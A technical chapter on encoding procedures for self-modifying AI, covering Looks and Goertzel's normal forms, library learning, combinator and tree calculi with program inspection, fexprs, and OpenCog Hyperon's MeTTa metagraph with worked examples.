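An encoding must also be able to express the behaviours that the system will need. Looks and Goertzel formalise this requirement using the space of behaviours *B*, a probability distribution *P* over the behaviours that the system is likely to need, and the set *R(n)* of all programs of size *n* or less. In their definition, *R(n)* *d*-covers (*B*, *P*) to extent *p* if a behaviour drawn at random from *P* has probability *p* of being within semantic distance *d* of some program in *R(n)*.

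Suppose an office agent will need one of ten routines, all equally likely. If programs of up to 20 symbols come close enough to seven of the ten, they cover the agent's needs to extent 0.7. Looks and Goertzel call an encoding tractable if it has properties such as these:

- For a fixed error *d*, the extent *p* rises quickly to 1 as longer programs become available.
- For a fixed extent *p*, the error *d* falls quickly to 0.
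- The shortest length *n* that gives a required *d* and *p* is as small as possible.
- Syntactic and semantic distance are highly correlated.

The definition also accounts for Lenat's experience. Whether short programs in an encoding cover the right behaviours depends on *P*. Short Lisp programs covered elementary mathematics well, but Lenat changed *P* when he asked for heuristics instead, and Lisp no longer suited it.

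An assessor can estimate the correlation between the size of an edit and the size of its effect in a particular system by making many random edits of different sizes to its procedures, running the old and new versions on the same inputs, and recording how much the outputs and running times change. The result holds only for the kinds of procedure and input in the sample, so an assessor who measures it on code that produces sales reports should not rely on it for code that controls payments.

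### A normal form for true-or-false formulas

To bring the two distances closer together, Looks and Goertzel propose normal forms, standard ways of writing a procedure that remove differences with no effect on what it does. Their simplest one is for Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false variables using `and`, `or` and `not`. It has three main rules:

- `not` may apply only to a single variable.
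- An `and` may contain variables, negated variables and `or` groups, but not another `and` directly.
- An `or` may contain variables, negated variables and `and` groups, but not another `or` directly.

Take this formula:

```
not( or( not(x), not( and(y, y) ) ) )
```

The first step in putting it in normal form is to move the outer `not` inwards. "Not (A or B)" means the same as "not A and not B", and two `not`s cancel, so the formula becomes `and(x, and(y, y))`. Merging the nested `and` into the outer one gives `and(x, y, y)`. The repeated `y` adds nothing, so removing it leaves `and(x, y)`, which has three symbols instead of the original eight.

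With two variables there are four possible inputs, so it is easy to count how many outputs an edit changes.

| Starting formula | Edit | Outputs that change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Remove the outer `not` | 4 of 4 |
| Original | Change one `y` to `x` | 0 of 4 |
| Normal form | Remove `y` | 1 of 4 |
| Normal form | Change `y` to `not(y)` | 2 of 4 |
| Normal form | Change `and` to `or` | 2 of 4 |

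In the original, one edit may change every output or none. In the normal form, reversing every output takes three edits: `and` becomes `or`, and each variable gets a `not`. Looks and Goertzel avoid the stricter normal forms in logic textbooks, which allow only two layers of `and` and `or`. Those forms can express every Boolean formula, but they often need very long expressions to do so, and they lose the nested structure that makes a program easy to divide into parts.

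Even in a normal form, some edits have large effects. If ten variables are joined by `and`, removing one changes the output for 1 of the 1,024 possible inputs, while replacing `and` with `or` changes it for 1,022. Looks and Goertzel therefore also want a restricted set of edits, each with a small effect, that together can still produce every formula. EURISKO's rule against replacing AND with OR was a restriction of this kind.

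### Edits that keep the meaning and edits that change it

A reduction is a change to a program that keeps its meaning, never makes it longer, and has no further effect if applied again. For instance, removing the repeated `x` reduces `and(x, x, y)` to `and(x, y)`. For arithmetic, a system can use the simplifier from ordinary algebra software.

Reductions rely on knowing what the parts of a program do. If `x` means "send the report", dropping a repeated `x` means one fewer report is sent. Swapping `x` and `y` may also matter if one has to happen before the other. Looks and Goertzel therefore give actions their own type and a sequential version of `and` that does not follow the ordinary rules of logic. Their encoding separates the two uses of AND from the start, whereas EURISKO detected the difference only after breaking some of its own code.

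Another kind of reduction takes something that a program does several times and turns it into a shared function. Looks and Goertzel give an example that looks like this in Lisp:

```
(list (* (+ a p q) r)
      (* (+ b p q) r)
      (* (+ c p q) r))
```

Not counting brackets, it has 19 symbols, one for `list` and six for each of the three lines. The lines differ only in their first variable, so a function can do the rest:

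```
(define (f x) (* (+ x p q) r))
(list (f a) (f b) (f c))
```

The definition takes 8 symbols, not counting the word `define`, and the list takes 7, for a total of 15. The saving depends on how often the pattern occurs. With two lines, both versions have 13 symbols, and with ten lines the count falls from 61 to 29. Lenat's ThenFinallyPrint slot saved space the same way, by storing the common part of many print commands once.

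A shared function also changes what a small edit does. Replacing one `p` in the long version changes one result, while editing `f` in the short version changes all three. This helps if the three calculations should always agree, since no one can update two and forget the third. If they only happened to look alike, an edit meant for one will spoil the others. A designer should therefore consider whether repeated code has a common purpose, as well as how many symbols a shared function would save.

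Some changes keep the meaning but do not simplify anything. Looks and Goertzel call these neutral transformations, and they are useful only as preparation for another edit. For example, the sales routine failed in a week with no records because it divided by zero. A system can first replace "divide" with "if true, divide; otherwise, set the average to 'none'". It can then replace "true" with "there are records", so that the routine no longer divides by zero. The first edit cannot change the routine's behaviour, because its condition is always true, so only the second needs a behavioural test.

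Looks and Goertzel doubt that a system could write complex programs without neutral transformations. But the number of possible transformations grows quickly with program size, and most are not useful. They suppose that a system could learn which ones are promising, or that people could program in that knowledge, but they do not show how well either approach would work.

Edits that do change the meaning remove, replace or insert parts while keeping the program in normal form. To keep running times under control, Looks and Goertzel propose writing loops with `fold`, an operation that goes through a list once and combines its items. A program that repeats steps only in this way always finishes, so an edit cannot create an endless loop, but the language can no longer express every computation. They also consider using combinators to avoid problems with variable names.

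### Tests beyond Boolean formulas

Most of this was a proposal. Looks and Goertzel extended their normal forms to numbers, lists, functions and actions, but said they had shown a closer match between the two distances "only in the Boolean case". The Boolean work came from Looks's thesis (2006), *Competent Program Evolution*, which introduced MOSES, a system that evolves programs. An earlier draft by Looks and Goertzel (2008), *A Representation of Programs for Learning and Reasoning*, also mentions successful tests on toy problems, such as steering a simulated ant along a trail.

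Later researchers studied over-representation in symbolic regression, the search for a numerical formula that fits a set of measurements. A common method is genetic programming, which keeps a population of formulas and repeatedly changes and recombines the better ones. *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024) used problems small enough to list every possible formula, with data on water flow in rough pipes and on the motion of galaxies. Genetic programming tried only a small fraction of the distinct formulas and kept testing equivalent versions of ones it had already tried. According to *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (2025), only around 40% of the formulas that such a search visited were unique.

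One remedy is an equality graph, a data structure that groups equivalent expressions, such as `2 * x`, `x * 2` and `x + x`. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (Olivetti de Franca and Kronberger, 2025) presents SymRegg, a search method built around this structure. SymRegg picks a stored formula, changes it and checks whether the result belongs to a group it has already visited. If the result is new, SymRegg stores it and works out its equivalent forms.

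An equality graph can keep equivalent versions of a formula that a normal form would discard. These duplicates may be useful. *Improving Genetic Programming* cites an argument that having many versions of a good formula gives a search more ways to reach it. Neutral transformations depend on the same idea, since `x + x` offers places to edit that `2 * x` does not. With an equality graph, a system can avoid testing the same behaviour twice and still start an edit from any of its written forms.

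These studies confirm that over-representation is a serious problem outside Boolean formulas, but they do not show that removing it makes small edits more predictable. *Improving Genetic Programming* explicitly aims to produce formulas the search has not visited, whether or not they behave like the ones they came from. The broader claim about full programming languages needs to be tested separately.

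### Learning a library of shared functions

Lenat suggested giving AM new basic operations once its definitions had grown to half a page, so that useful concepts would again be short. Library learning does this automatically. A system finds patterns shared by programs that solve earlier tasks and adds these patterns to its language as new functions.

*DreamCoder* (2020) alternates between solving tasks and improving its language. In its wake phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, using a neural network to choose which components to try. In its sleep phase, it turns patterns in the successful programs into new functions and trains the network on made-up tasks generated from the enlarged language. DreamCoder built libraries this way that included basic ideas from recursive programming, vector algebra and physics. A program that would be long in the original language may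 need only a few calls to the new functions, so a short search can find it.

Finding common patterns is hard when programs express the same idea differently. If one program contains `plus(a, p)` and another contains `plus(p, a)`, a comparison of their trees may miss the match. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) describes a method that handles this with equality graphs and rules such as "the order of addition does not matter". The tool Stitch gives guarantees about how good its shared functions are but does not use such rules. Normal forms address the same problem by making programs look alike before the comparison.

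*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) points out that most systems of this kind also need a fixed collection of programs and a lot of computation. The study looked at people and models that had to form shared functions while their tasks kept changing. A function that shortens earlier programs may not help with later tasks, so the system has to predict how *P* will change, in Looks and Goertzel's terms.

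Shortening programs does not have to make them less reliable. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) tested Librarian, a system that rewrites a group of programs around a shared library. On ten collections of programming-contest solutions, it reduced the total description length by 47%, using an average of about ten library functions. The share of tests passed rose by 6.3 percentage points to 90.7%. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) achieved only a 23% reduction and an 84.4% pass rate. On whole software repositories, the coding agents of the time failed to produce useful rewrites even with human help. The study measured length and correctness, but not whether the rewritten programs were easier to change later.

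Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined LEGO-Prover and TroVE, two systems in which language models write mathematical tools for later use, and found that they very rarely reused a stored function. Further experiments suggested that the accuracy gains reported for both systems came mostly from correcting errors and comparing several answers. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) then found that LEGO-Prover did no better than simple prompting when both had the same amount of computation.

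A growing library and a rising score are weak evidence that a system has improved its encoding. An assessor should count how often later programs call the functions added to the library, and compare the system with one that has no library but uses the same amount of computation. To find out whether the library has made editing easier, the assessor should have both systems make the same small changes and count how many have only the intended effect.

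## Combinator trees and programs that inspect programs

Variables make a procedure easier for people to read but harder for a program to edit. A name such as `x` has its meaning only within its scope, the `lambda` that introduces it. A program that copies `(* 2 x)` from one procedure into another may put it where `x` has a different meaning or is undefined. Combinator trees contain no variables, so a program can move any part of one without changing that part's meaning.

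### How names go wrong

This Lisp procedure takes a number and returns a second procedure, which adds that number to its own input:

```
(lambda (x) (lambda (y) (+ x y)))
```

Suppose an editing program wants a version that always adds the cost of postage, which the rest of the code calls `y`. If it removes the outer `lambda` and replaces `x` with `y`, it gets this:

```
(lambda (y) (+ y y))
```

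The result doubles its input and leaves out postage because the inner `lambda` has captured the `y` that was supposed to come from outside. To prevent this, the editor has to rename the inner variable first, which gives `(lambda (z) (+ y z))`.

Renaming and substitution must be defined carefully because, as Kamareddine (2024) points out in *Substitution in the λ-Calculus and the role of the Curry School*, renaming relies on some form of substitution, and substitution works only if some form of renaming is already in place.

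Each variable's name can be replaced by the number of `lambda`s between it and the one that introduced it, so `x` in the first procedure above becomes 1 and `y` becomes 0. *Programs as Data Structures in λSF-Calculus* (Jay, 2016) uses this method in machine-checked proofs. Numbering makes renaming unnecessary, but an editor that moves code into or out of a `lambda` may have to renumber the variables in that code.

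### Removing variables with S, K and I

In combinator notation, a function stands to the left of its input and takes one input at a time. In `plus 3 4`, `plus` takes 3 and returns a function, which then takes 4. Three combinators are enough for the translation:

```
I x      →  x
K x y    →  x
S f g x  →  f x (g x)
```

`I` returns its input, and `K` keeps its first input and discards the second. `S` gives the same input to two functions, then applies the first result to the second. The lowercase letters stand for inputs in the rules and never appear in a program. `I` is only a convenience, because `S K K` does the same thing, with `S K K x` becoming `K x (K x)` and then `x`.

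To turn an expression that contains `x` into a function of `x`, a translator works through its parts:

- It replaces `x` with `I`.
- It replaces any other symbol `c` with `K c`.
- It replaces an application `M N` with `S M' N'`, where `M'` and `N'` are the translations of `M` and `N`.

Every translated part is a function that takes the value of `x`. `I` returns the value, `K c` returns `c` whatever the value is, and `S` passes the value to both halves of an application.

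The expression `plus x x`, which doubles a number, is the application of `plus x` to `x`. Its translation goes like this:

```
plus        becomes   K plus
x           becomes   I
plus x      becomes   S (K plus) I
plus x x    becomes   S (S (K plus) I) I
```

The part `S (K plus) I` takes a value and returns `plus` applied to that value. Since `plus` does this already, the whole program simplifies to `S plus I`. Both versions double the number 3:

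```
S (S (K plus) I) I 3              S plus I 3
→ S (K plus) I 3 (I 3)            → plus 3 (I 3)
→ K plus 3 (I 3) (I 3)            → plus 3 3
→ plus (I 3) (I 3)                → 6
→ plus 3 3
→ 6
```

Some edits stay simple in this form, such as replacing the last `I` in `S plus I` with `K 3` to get `S plus (K 3)`, which adds three to its input. An edit to a tree of pure combinators can't cause a syntax error. *A Logic Programming Playground for Lambda Terms, Combinators, Types and Tree-based Arithmetic* (2015) uses a single combinator, X, and every binary tree of Xs is a program that an interpreter can run.

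The edited program may not be sensible, though. For example, if an edit changes `S plus I` to `K plus I`, applying the result to 3 produces `plus 3`, a function that still needs a second number. Combinators prevent mistakes with variable names, but a small edit can still have a large effect.

### The cost in size and readability

The translation rules determine how much a program grows. An expression with *n* symbols contains *n* − 1 applications, each of which adds an `S`. Each `x` becomes one symbol and every other symbol becomes two, so if `x` occurs *k* times, the result has 3*n* − *k* − 1 symbols. For `plus x x`, that is 9 − 2 − 1 = 6.

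Removing one variable therefore less than triples the size, but the growth compounds when a function has several. In the function of `x` and `y` that returns `plus x y`, removing `y` turns 3 symbols into 7, and then removing `x` turns those into 19. With *v* variables, the plain rules can multiply the size by almost 3 to the power *v*.

Two shortcuts can make translated programs much shorter. A translator can replace `S (K M) I` with `M`, and it can use `K M` for any part `M` that does not contain the variable. These shortcuts reduce the 19-symbol program to `plus`, which does the same thing. In one of Jay's examples, a function that returns the second of its two inputs takes 14 symbols without the `K M` shortcut but becomes `K I` with it.

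Combinator trees are harder for people to read because they have no variable names. Someone checking a sales routine can guess what `price` means, but `S plus I` gives little hint that it doubles a number. A designer who wants people to check the procedures will need to keep either a version with variables or a program that translates the combinators back into one.

### Why S and K cannot look inside a program

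`S` and `K` can express any computation, but a program made from them cannot examine the structure of another program that it receives as input. Consider `S K K` and `S K S`. Both return their input unchanged, because for any `M`:

```
S K M x  →  K x (M x)  →  x
```

`S K K` and `S K S` both return their input unchanged. A program with intensional access could detect that the first ends in `K` and the second in `S`, but no program made from `S` and `K` can do this. The calculus of `S` and `K` remains consistent when we add a rule that functions with the same output for every input are equal. Under this rule, `S K K` equals `S K S`, so any program must give equal results for the two. A program that returned "true" for one and "false" for the other would make true equal to false, which contradicts that consistency.

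*Encoding the Factorisation Calculus* (Rowe, 2015) describes Barry Jay and Thomas Given-Wilson's general theorem that no combination of `S` and `K` can split a combinator into its parts, even though a computer can do this. A programmer can get around this limit by first translating the program into data, such as a number or a list, but something outside the calculus has to do the translating.

### An operator that takes programs apart

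Jay and Given-Wilson's SF-calculus replaces `K` with a factorisation operator, `F`, which splits a program into its two halves:

```
F O M N      →  M        if O is a single S or F
F (P Q) M N  →  N P Q    if P Q is still waiting for inputs
```

`F` takes the program to examine and two responses. If the program is a single operator, `F` returns the first response. Otherwise, it passes the program's two parts to the second response. `F F` can replace `K` as a separate operator, because `F F M N` becomes `M`.

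This is enough to tell the two identity functions apart. With `K I` as the second response, `F` returns the right half of whatever it examines:

```
F (S K S) I (K I)  →  K I (S K) S  →  I S  →  S
F (S K K) I (K I)  →  K I (S K) K  →  I K  →  K
```

A program can compare any two finished programs by repeatedly splitting them. A program is finished if no rule applies to it until it receives more inputs. A single operator never equals a compound program, and two compound programs are equal if their left halves match and their right halves match.

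`F` can examine a program only once it has no steps left to run, or the answer would depend on timing. For example, `K K S` has a right half, `S`, but after one step it becomes `K`, which has no right half in the notation used here. This is a problem for recursive programs, which are usually written with a function `fix` for which `fix f` becomes `f (fix f)`, then `f (f (fix f))`, and so on without end. Jay solves this with a combinator called `wait`, which delays the next expansion until the program receives an input, so that another program can examine it before then.

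A program can also carry a tag that has no effect on its results. `S (K M) (S K T)` gives the same result as `M` for every input, but contains a tag `T` that `F` can read. Jay suggests using tags to record types. A designer could also use one to record where a procedure came from. But a simplifier that preserves only a program's outputs would reduce the whole program to `M`, deleting the tag, because `S K T` returns its input unchanged.

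`F` adds no computing power in the sense that it does not make any new function on numbers computable. Rowe showed this by building a faithful simulation of SF-calculus in the λ-calculus, the mathematical notation behind `lambda`. Jay proved that no translation from SF-calculus to the λ-calculus can preserve both its equations and the direct application of one program to another. The two results are compatible because Rowe's simulation represents SF programs as data and processes them with rewriting rules. In practice, `F` lets one program inspect another without first translating it into data.

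### Programs as plain binary trees

Jay's later tree calculus has only one operator, written here as △. A program is a tree of identical nodes, each with at most two branches. A node with no branches is a leaf, one with a single branch is a stem, and one with two is a fork. Applying one tree to another attaches the second as a new branch at the root of the first. When the root has three branches, one of five rules applies:

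```
1.   △ △ y z              →  y
2.   △ (△ x) y z          →  x z (y z)
3a.  △ (△ w x) y △        →  w
3b.  △ (△ w x) y (△ u)    →  x u
3c.  △ (△ w x) y (△ u v)  →  y u v
```

The shape of the first branch determines the rule. If the first branch is a leaf, the node acts like `K`, and if it is a stem, the node acts like `S`. If it is a fork, the node inspects the third branch and responds according to whether it is a leaf, a stem or a fork. Jay's book *Reflective Programs in Tree Calculus* had three rules, one of which both copied inputs and inspected programs. Johannes Bader suggested the five-rule version, in which each rule does a single job (Jay 2024, *Turning Poetry into Prose*).

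Let false be a leaf, `△`, and true be a stem, `△ △`. The program "not", which swaps them, is:

```
not  =  △ (△ (△ △) (△ △ △)) △

         △
        / \
       △   △
      / \
     △   △
     |  / \
     △ △   △
```

For false, the third branch is a leaf, so rule 3a returns `w`, which is `△ △`:

```
not false  =  △ (△ (△ △) (△ △ △)) △ △
           →  △ △                          by rule 3a
           =  true
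```

For true, the third branch is a stem, so rule 3b applies `x`, which is `△ △ △`, to the leaf inside the stem:

```
not true   =  △ (△ (△ △) (△ △ △)) △ (△ △)
           →  △ △ △ △                      by rule 3b
           →  △                            by rule 1
           =  false
```

A program that measures size needs one rule for each shape. A leaf's size is 1, a stem's is 1 plus the size of its branch, and a fork's is 1 plus the sizes of both branches. By these rules, "not" has size 8. The size program is itself a tree, so it can measure its own size, which is 168 nodes according to *Tree calculus is minimal, Turing-complete, reflective, modular*, a website that Bader maintains.

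In Lisp, a program can compare two quoted lists, but this does not compare the functions that `eval` makes from them. Jay regards quotation as a first step towards programs that analyse programs. In tree calculus, a program can inspect the same tree that runs, so quotation is unnecessary.

Tree calculus makes inspection simple, but it doesn't necessarily make edits predictable. For example, removing one leaf from the program for "not", by changing `△ △` to `△`, makes it return false whether its input is true or false. The published rules and demonstrations show that tree programs can inspect themselves, but they do not measure how often an automatic editor would improve a program.

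### The price of inspection

Inspection limits what a compiler can do, because simplifying one program can change the behaviour of another that inspects it. If `(+ 1 2)` and `3` are interchangeable everywhere, the compiler can replace the first with the second before the program runs.

Mitchell Wand's 1998 paper *The Theory of Fexprs Is Trivial* showed how inspection can remove this freedom. A fexpr is a Lisp function that receives its inputs as unevaluated code. In `(f (+ 1 2))`, an ordinary function `f` receives the number 3, while a fexpr receives the three-item list `(+ 1 2)` and can inspect it. A program can pass fexprs like other values, so a compiler may be unable to determine whether `f` is one until the program runs.

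Wand's theorem concerns contextual equivalence, which holds between two expressions if swapping one for the other inside any larger program never changes that program's result. The larger program can contain a fexpr that reads the expression and returns true for one particular text and false for any other, so any difference in the text can change the result. DAY (2012) states in the newsgroup post *Is contextual equivalence of a language with quote and eval, like Scheme* that two expressions are equivalent exactly when they are the same up to the names of their bound variables. No piece of code can then be safely replaced by a different piece in every program, and a compiler has to know how the rest of the program will use the code before replacing it.

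Ordinary quotation may be less harmful. DAY quotes the computer scientist Albert Meyer's view, given without proof, that `quote` "seems safe enough" in Lisp because it acts only when Lisp reads the code and cannot be passed to a function as an input. A compiler can therefore identify quoted code in advance.

John Shutt accepted Wand's theorem but rejected the conclusion that fexprs leave nothing useful to prove. Ordinary Lisp evaluates every expression except quoted ones. The calculus in Shutt (2010), *Fexprs as the basis of Lisp function application*, does the reverse, and treats an expression as data unless something marks it for evaluation:

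```
(+ 1 2)             a list that programs can read
[eval (+ 1 2) e]    a computation that programs cannot read
```

The environment `e` is a table that gives the meaning of each name. If `+` means addition in `e`, then `[eval (+ 1 2) e]` equals 3, and either can safely replace the other anywhere because no program can inspect the computation's parts. The list `(+ 1 2)` remains different from the number 3, as Wand's theorem requires.

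Shutt restates Wand's result as the general principle that no two different objects are equivalent if programs can take them apart completely. A language's designer can decide which objects those are. In Kernel, which Shutt designed, fexprs can take apart lists but not environments, the fexprs that a program has defined, or computations in progress. This gives a compiler some valid equations, but it must still work out whether a particular piece of code will run or become data.

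Careless rules for inspection can also make all programs equal. Shutt imagines a calculus in which a program can extract the right half of any quoted expression, and equal expressions are interchangeable even inside quotes. For any programs `A` and `B`, `K K A` and `K K B` both reduce to `K`, so they are equal. Quoting both and extracting their right halves then gives `A` = `B`, so the equations no longer distinguish between any two programs.

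SF-calculus avoids this because `F` inspects `K K A` only after it has become `K`. But adding the rule that functions with identical outputs are equal would lead to the same contradiction. `S K A` and `S K B` would then be equal, and `F` could extract `A` from one and `B` from the other. Jay therefore uses two kinds of equality, one for structure and one for behaviour, and leaves the splitting rule out of the behavioural one. The two doubling programs, `S (S (K plus) I) I` and `S plus I`, are equal only behaviourally.

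A designer should therefore state which code other programs may inspect. An office agent could keep its sales routine as a readable tree for editing and run an optimised copy that no program can read. A compiler could then change the copy in any way that kept its results the same. The agent would have to rebuild the copy after each edit to the tree, and an assessor would have to check that the copy still did what the tree described.

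### Interpreters that a type checker can accept

A self-interpreter is an interpreter written in the language it interprets. If a system holds its interpreter as an editable procedure, a type checker could catch some faulty edits before they run. But the interpreter has to handle programs of many types, so it is difficult to give the interpreter itself a type.

Jay gives every tree program a type that records its exact structure, then adds rules for using that program as a function. By rule 1, a fork whose branches are a leaf and some value `y` always returns `y`, so if `y` has type Y, the program can be treated as a function from any type to Y. Jay handles recursion, where a program has to be applied to itself, by adding a typing rule instead of a new operator. The five-rule calculus made typing easier because inspecting a program had taken many steps under the original three rules, and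 every step needed a type.

As Bader notes, the type system in Jay's 2025 paper *Typed Program Analysis without Encodings* can type a self-interpreter. A correct type does not guarantee a useful interpreter, because in a language with general recursion, an interpreter that runs forever can also pass the type checker.

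## Typed atom graphs that hold knowledge and procedures together

A combinator tree holds little besides a procedure, so the facts the procedure uses, its test results and the reason for its last change have to go somewhere else. OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle the full range of tasks that people can), can store all of these with the procedure in one graph, the AtomSpace. A program can use the same kind of query to look up a fact, find the procedures that depend on it and rewrite one of them.

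### Atoms, links and types

In an ordinary graph, each link joins two nodes, while a hypergraph's links can join any number. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) explain in *OpenCog Hyperon* that the AtomSpace is a metagraph, and they call both its nodes and its links "atoms". A metagraph's links can also point to other links, so it can directly hold nested expressions such as program code.

Here is a small store written in MeTTa, the language of OpenCog's successor system, Hyperon:

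```
(price pen 5)
(= (charge $x) (+ (* 2 $x) 1))
```

The first line records the fact that a shop buys pens at 5 each. The second is a rewrite rule that calculates what the shop charges as double the purchase price, plus 1 for postage. Names that begin with `$` are variables.

In the graph, the fact is a single link to the nodes `price`, `pen` and `5`. The rule takes four links:

```
link 1:   =        link 2   link 3
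link 2:   charge   $x
link 3:   +        link 4   1
link 4:   *        2        $x
```

Links 1 and 3 point to other links, which an ordinary graph or a hypergraph does not allow. Links 2 and 4 point to the same `$x` node. An atom can also have a type, such as "number" or "function from numbers to numbers", and the statement that gives an atom its type is also an expression in the store.

### Running a rule and then rewriting it

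To find the charge for a pen, a program evaluates this expression:

```
(match &self (price pen $p) (charge $p))
```

Here `&self` is the store that contains the program itself. After it come a pattern to look for and the result to return. The interpreter works in three steps:

1. It matches the pattern to the fact, with `$p` equal to 5, and gets `(charge 5)`.
2. It searches for a rule whose left side matches `(charge 5)`. It finds the charging rule, with `$x` equal to 5, and gets `(+ (* 2 5) 1)`.
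3. It computes 11. The symbols `+` and `*` are grounded atoms, which run code from outside the graph.

If the interpreter finds no matching rule in step 2, it returns the expression unchanged. A misspelt `(chrage 5)` therefore produces `(chrage 5)`, with no error message.

A second rule can change the first:

```
(= (reprice $new)
   (match &self (= (charge $x) (+ (* $old $x) 1))
      (replace (= (charge $x) (+ (* $old $x) 1))
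               (= (charge $x) (+ (* $new $x) 1)))))
```

`replace` is shorthand for two MeTTa operations, one that removes an atom and one that adds an atom. Evaluating `(reprice 3)` finds the charging rule, with `$old` equal to 2, and replaces it with one that multiplies by 3. The query about the pen now returns 16. Since `reprice` is also an expression in the store, a third rule could change it in the same way, so the language allows a system to change the rules it uses to change other rules.

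`reprice` has to remove the old rule because MeTTa allows several rules for the same expression and returns all their results. If `reprice` only added the new rule, the pen would cost both 11 and 16. MeTTa allows this by design, and programs can make use of it. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (Goertzel, 2021) defines a random true-or-false value with two rules, `(= bin 0)` and `(= bin 1)`.

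A program can also ask which procedures have a certain structure:

```
(match &self (= ($f $x) (+ (* 2 $x) 1)) $f)
```

With the original rule in the store, this query returns `charge`. A program can use such queries to inspect the definitions of other programs, if they are written in MeTTa.

Both stored expressions and queries can contain variables. The interpreter looks for values that make the two expressions identical, a process called unification. For example, matching the query `(Implies (Human Socrates) $y)` with the stored expression `(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))` sets `$x` to `Socrates` and `$y` to `(Mortal Socrates)`. If the query and the stored expression both use the name `$x`, the interpreter treats them as different variables.

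Unification also lets a rule run backwards. In an example from *OpenCog Hyperon*, anything that croaks and eats flies is a frog, and frogs are green. Given a query for something green, the interpreter works back through the rules and finds Fritz, the only animal in the store that croaks and eats flies.

### From Atomese to MeTTa

Ben Goertzel's group built the AtomSpace for an earlier system, the Novamente Cognition Engine, and released large parts of it as OpenCog in 2008. Linas Vepstas then wrote a tool for finding patterns in the AtomSpace graph, and that tool grew into a way of programming. OpenCog's language, Atomese, was meant more for algorithms to read and write than for people. Its queries and rules were graphs stored in the AtomSpace alongside the data, so one rule could modify another.

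OpenCog was hard to use and did not scale well. When two of its developers connected it to Torch, a library for neural networks, it ran far more slowly than the networks did. The developers began Hyperon as a nearly complete rewrite. OpenCog's language, Atomese, had put much of its program logic inside the pattern matcher, whereas Hyperon's language, MeTTa, keeps the matcher simple and puts the logic in the language around it. Adam Vandervorst, one of the developers, describes MeTTa as radically simplified. It has no `lambda` or built-in quotation, and only four kinds of atom: symbols, variables, grounded atoms and expressions.

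Alexey Potapov, a main developer of MeTTa, explains in *OpenCog Hyperon* why the team did not use existing tools. Graph databases need extra nodes to represent links that point to links, and none of their query engines could match variables in both the query and the stored data. A library for Python would have left most procedures in Python code, which the system could not reason about. Potapov also wanted logical reasoning, evolutionary program learning and other methods to share one store, because AI programs cannot use each other's rules when those rules are written in separate ordinary code.

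This flexibility can make programs hard for people to read. Vandervorst starts with a clear rule, `(= (succ $x) (S $x))`, which gives the successor of a number. MeTTa lets a running program rename symbols, even `=`, so the same rule could become `(If (Has $money) (make $money))`. Vandervorst's remedy is an editing tool that shows what each symbol currently does.

### What the operational semantics fixes

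An operational semantics is a set of rules for how a running program gets from one state to the next. In Meredith, Goertzel and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-MeTTa*, a state has four parts: an input, a knowledge base, a workspace and an output. The main rules are:

| Rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| Query | Takes an expression from the input, finds every matching `=` rule and puts the results in the workspace |
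| Chain | Does the same for an expression already in the workspace |
| Transform | Finds a pattern in the knowledge base and fills in a template |
| AddAtom and RemAtom | Add an expression to the knowledge base or remove one |
| Output | Moves a result from the workspace to the output |

These rules determine what happens when a program edits itself. The knowledge base holds both facts and procedures, and AddAtom and RemAtom treat them alike. A new rule is available from the next step onwards. If two rules match, Query uses both, which is why the careless version of `reprice` produces two prices. The semantics does not specify the order of the results.

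The semantics also defines two programs as equivalent if, roughly, each can match every step of the other that an outside observer can see. This relation is called bisimulation. The workspace is separate from the output partly because observers may not see what happens in the workspace. Meredith and colleagues use this definition of equivalence to prove that a translation from MeTTa into another language is correct. But no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, so an editor can't always check whether an edit has preserved a procedure's behaviour.

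In a second version of the rules, every step uses up tokens, and a step can happen only if some tokens would remain afterwards. A program stuck in a loop of rewriting itself would eventually run out of tokens. This budget limits how much a program can change but doesn't restrict which parts it can change.

An interpreter can still depart from the specification. *Functional Programming with Hypergraph Transformation* (2026) includes an interpreter of about 500 lines for a different graph-rewriting language. The paper does not prove that the interpreter follows the language's formal rules, but the small size should make a later proof easier.

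### What types can rule out

A programmer can declare that `charge` takes a number and returns a number:

```
(: charge (-> Number Number))
```

In the design Goertzel describes, the interpreter checks types as it matches patterns and evaluates expressions. If another line declares `pen` to be an item, the interpreter can reject `(charge pen)`. MeTTa's typing is gradual, so programmers may leave out any type declaration. If `pen` has no type, `(charge pen)` has no type either, and the interpreter reports no error.

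MeTTa also supports dependent types, which can contain values. The type of a list can include its length, so a designer could require a weekly report to contain seven daily totals. The checker could then reject an edit that removes Sunday's total, but it would still accept the change from 2 to 3 in the charging rule.

The automatic type check in Goertzel's design also does not apply `=` rules, so it cannot work out that a list of length "one plus one" has length two. Including those rules would turn every type check into a full run of the interpreter. The check runs when an expression is used, so a badly typed rule could remain in the store unnoticed until something calls it.

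Types only weakly limit a program that can edit the whole graph. The declaration for `charge` is an atom too, so the program can remove it and then make the edit that the declaration would have blocked. For types to restrict self-modification, the designer must prevent the program from changing the declarations, for example with write permissions.

*Gradual Metaprogramming* (2025) studies a language stricter than MeTTa for writing programs that generate other programs. Types are required in the generated code but optional in the generator. A generator that passes the type checker may produce a well-typed program, stop with an error that identifies the faulty part, or run forever. The paper proves that it cannot get stuck in a state with no next step, but this proof does not cover MeTTa.

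### How graphs compare with trees

If two procedures both contain `(* 2 $x)`, the AtomSpace by default stores the expression once and points to it twice, whereas separate trees would each contain a copy. This saves space and makes it easy to find everything that uses the expression. `reprice` removes and adds whole rules, so it affects only one of the procedures, but an editor that changed the shared expression in place would affect both.

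Sharing also complicates deletion. Goertzel outlines two standard ways to define graph rewriting, both of which extend to metagraphs. In single-pushout rewriting, deleting a node also deletes every link attached to it. In double-pushout rewriting, a rule can delete a node only if it explicitly deletes all those links. If an editor tried to delete `pen`, the single-pushout version would also remove the price and could break any procedure that mentions pens. The double-pushout version would block the edit unless the rule explicitly deleted every link attached to `pen`, which is safer for a system that edits itself.

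A graph can record where a procedure came from without changing the procedure:

```
(written-by (= (charge $x) (+ (* 2 $x) 1)) Ana)
```

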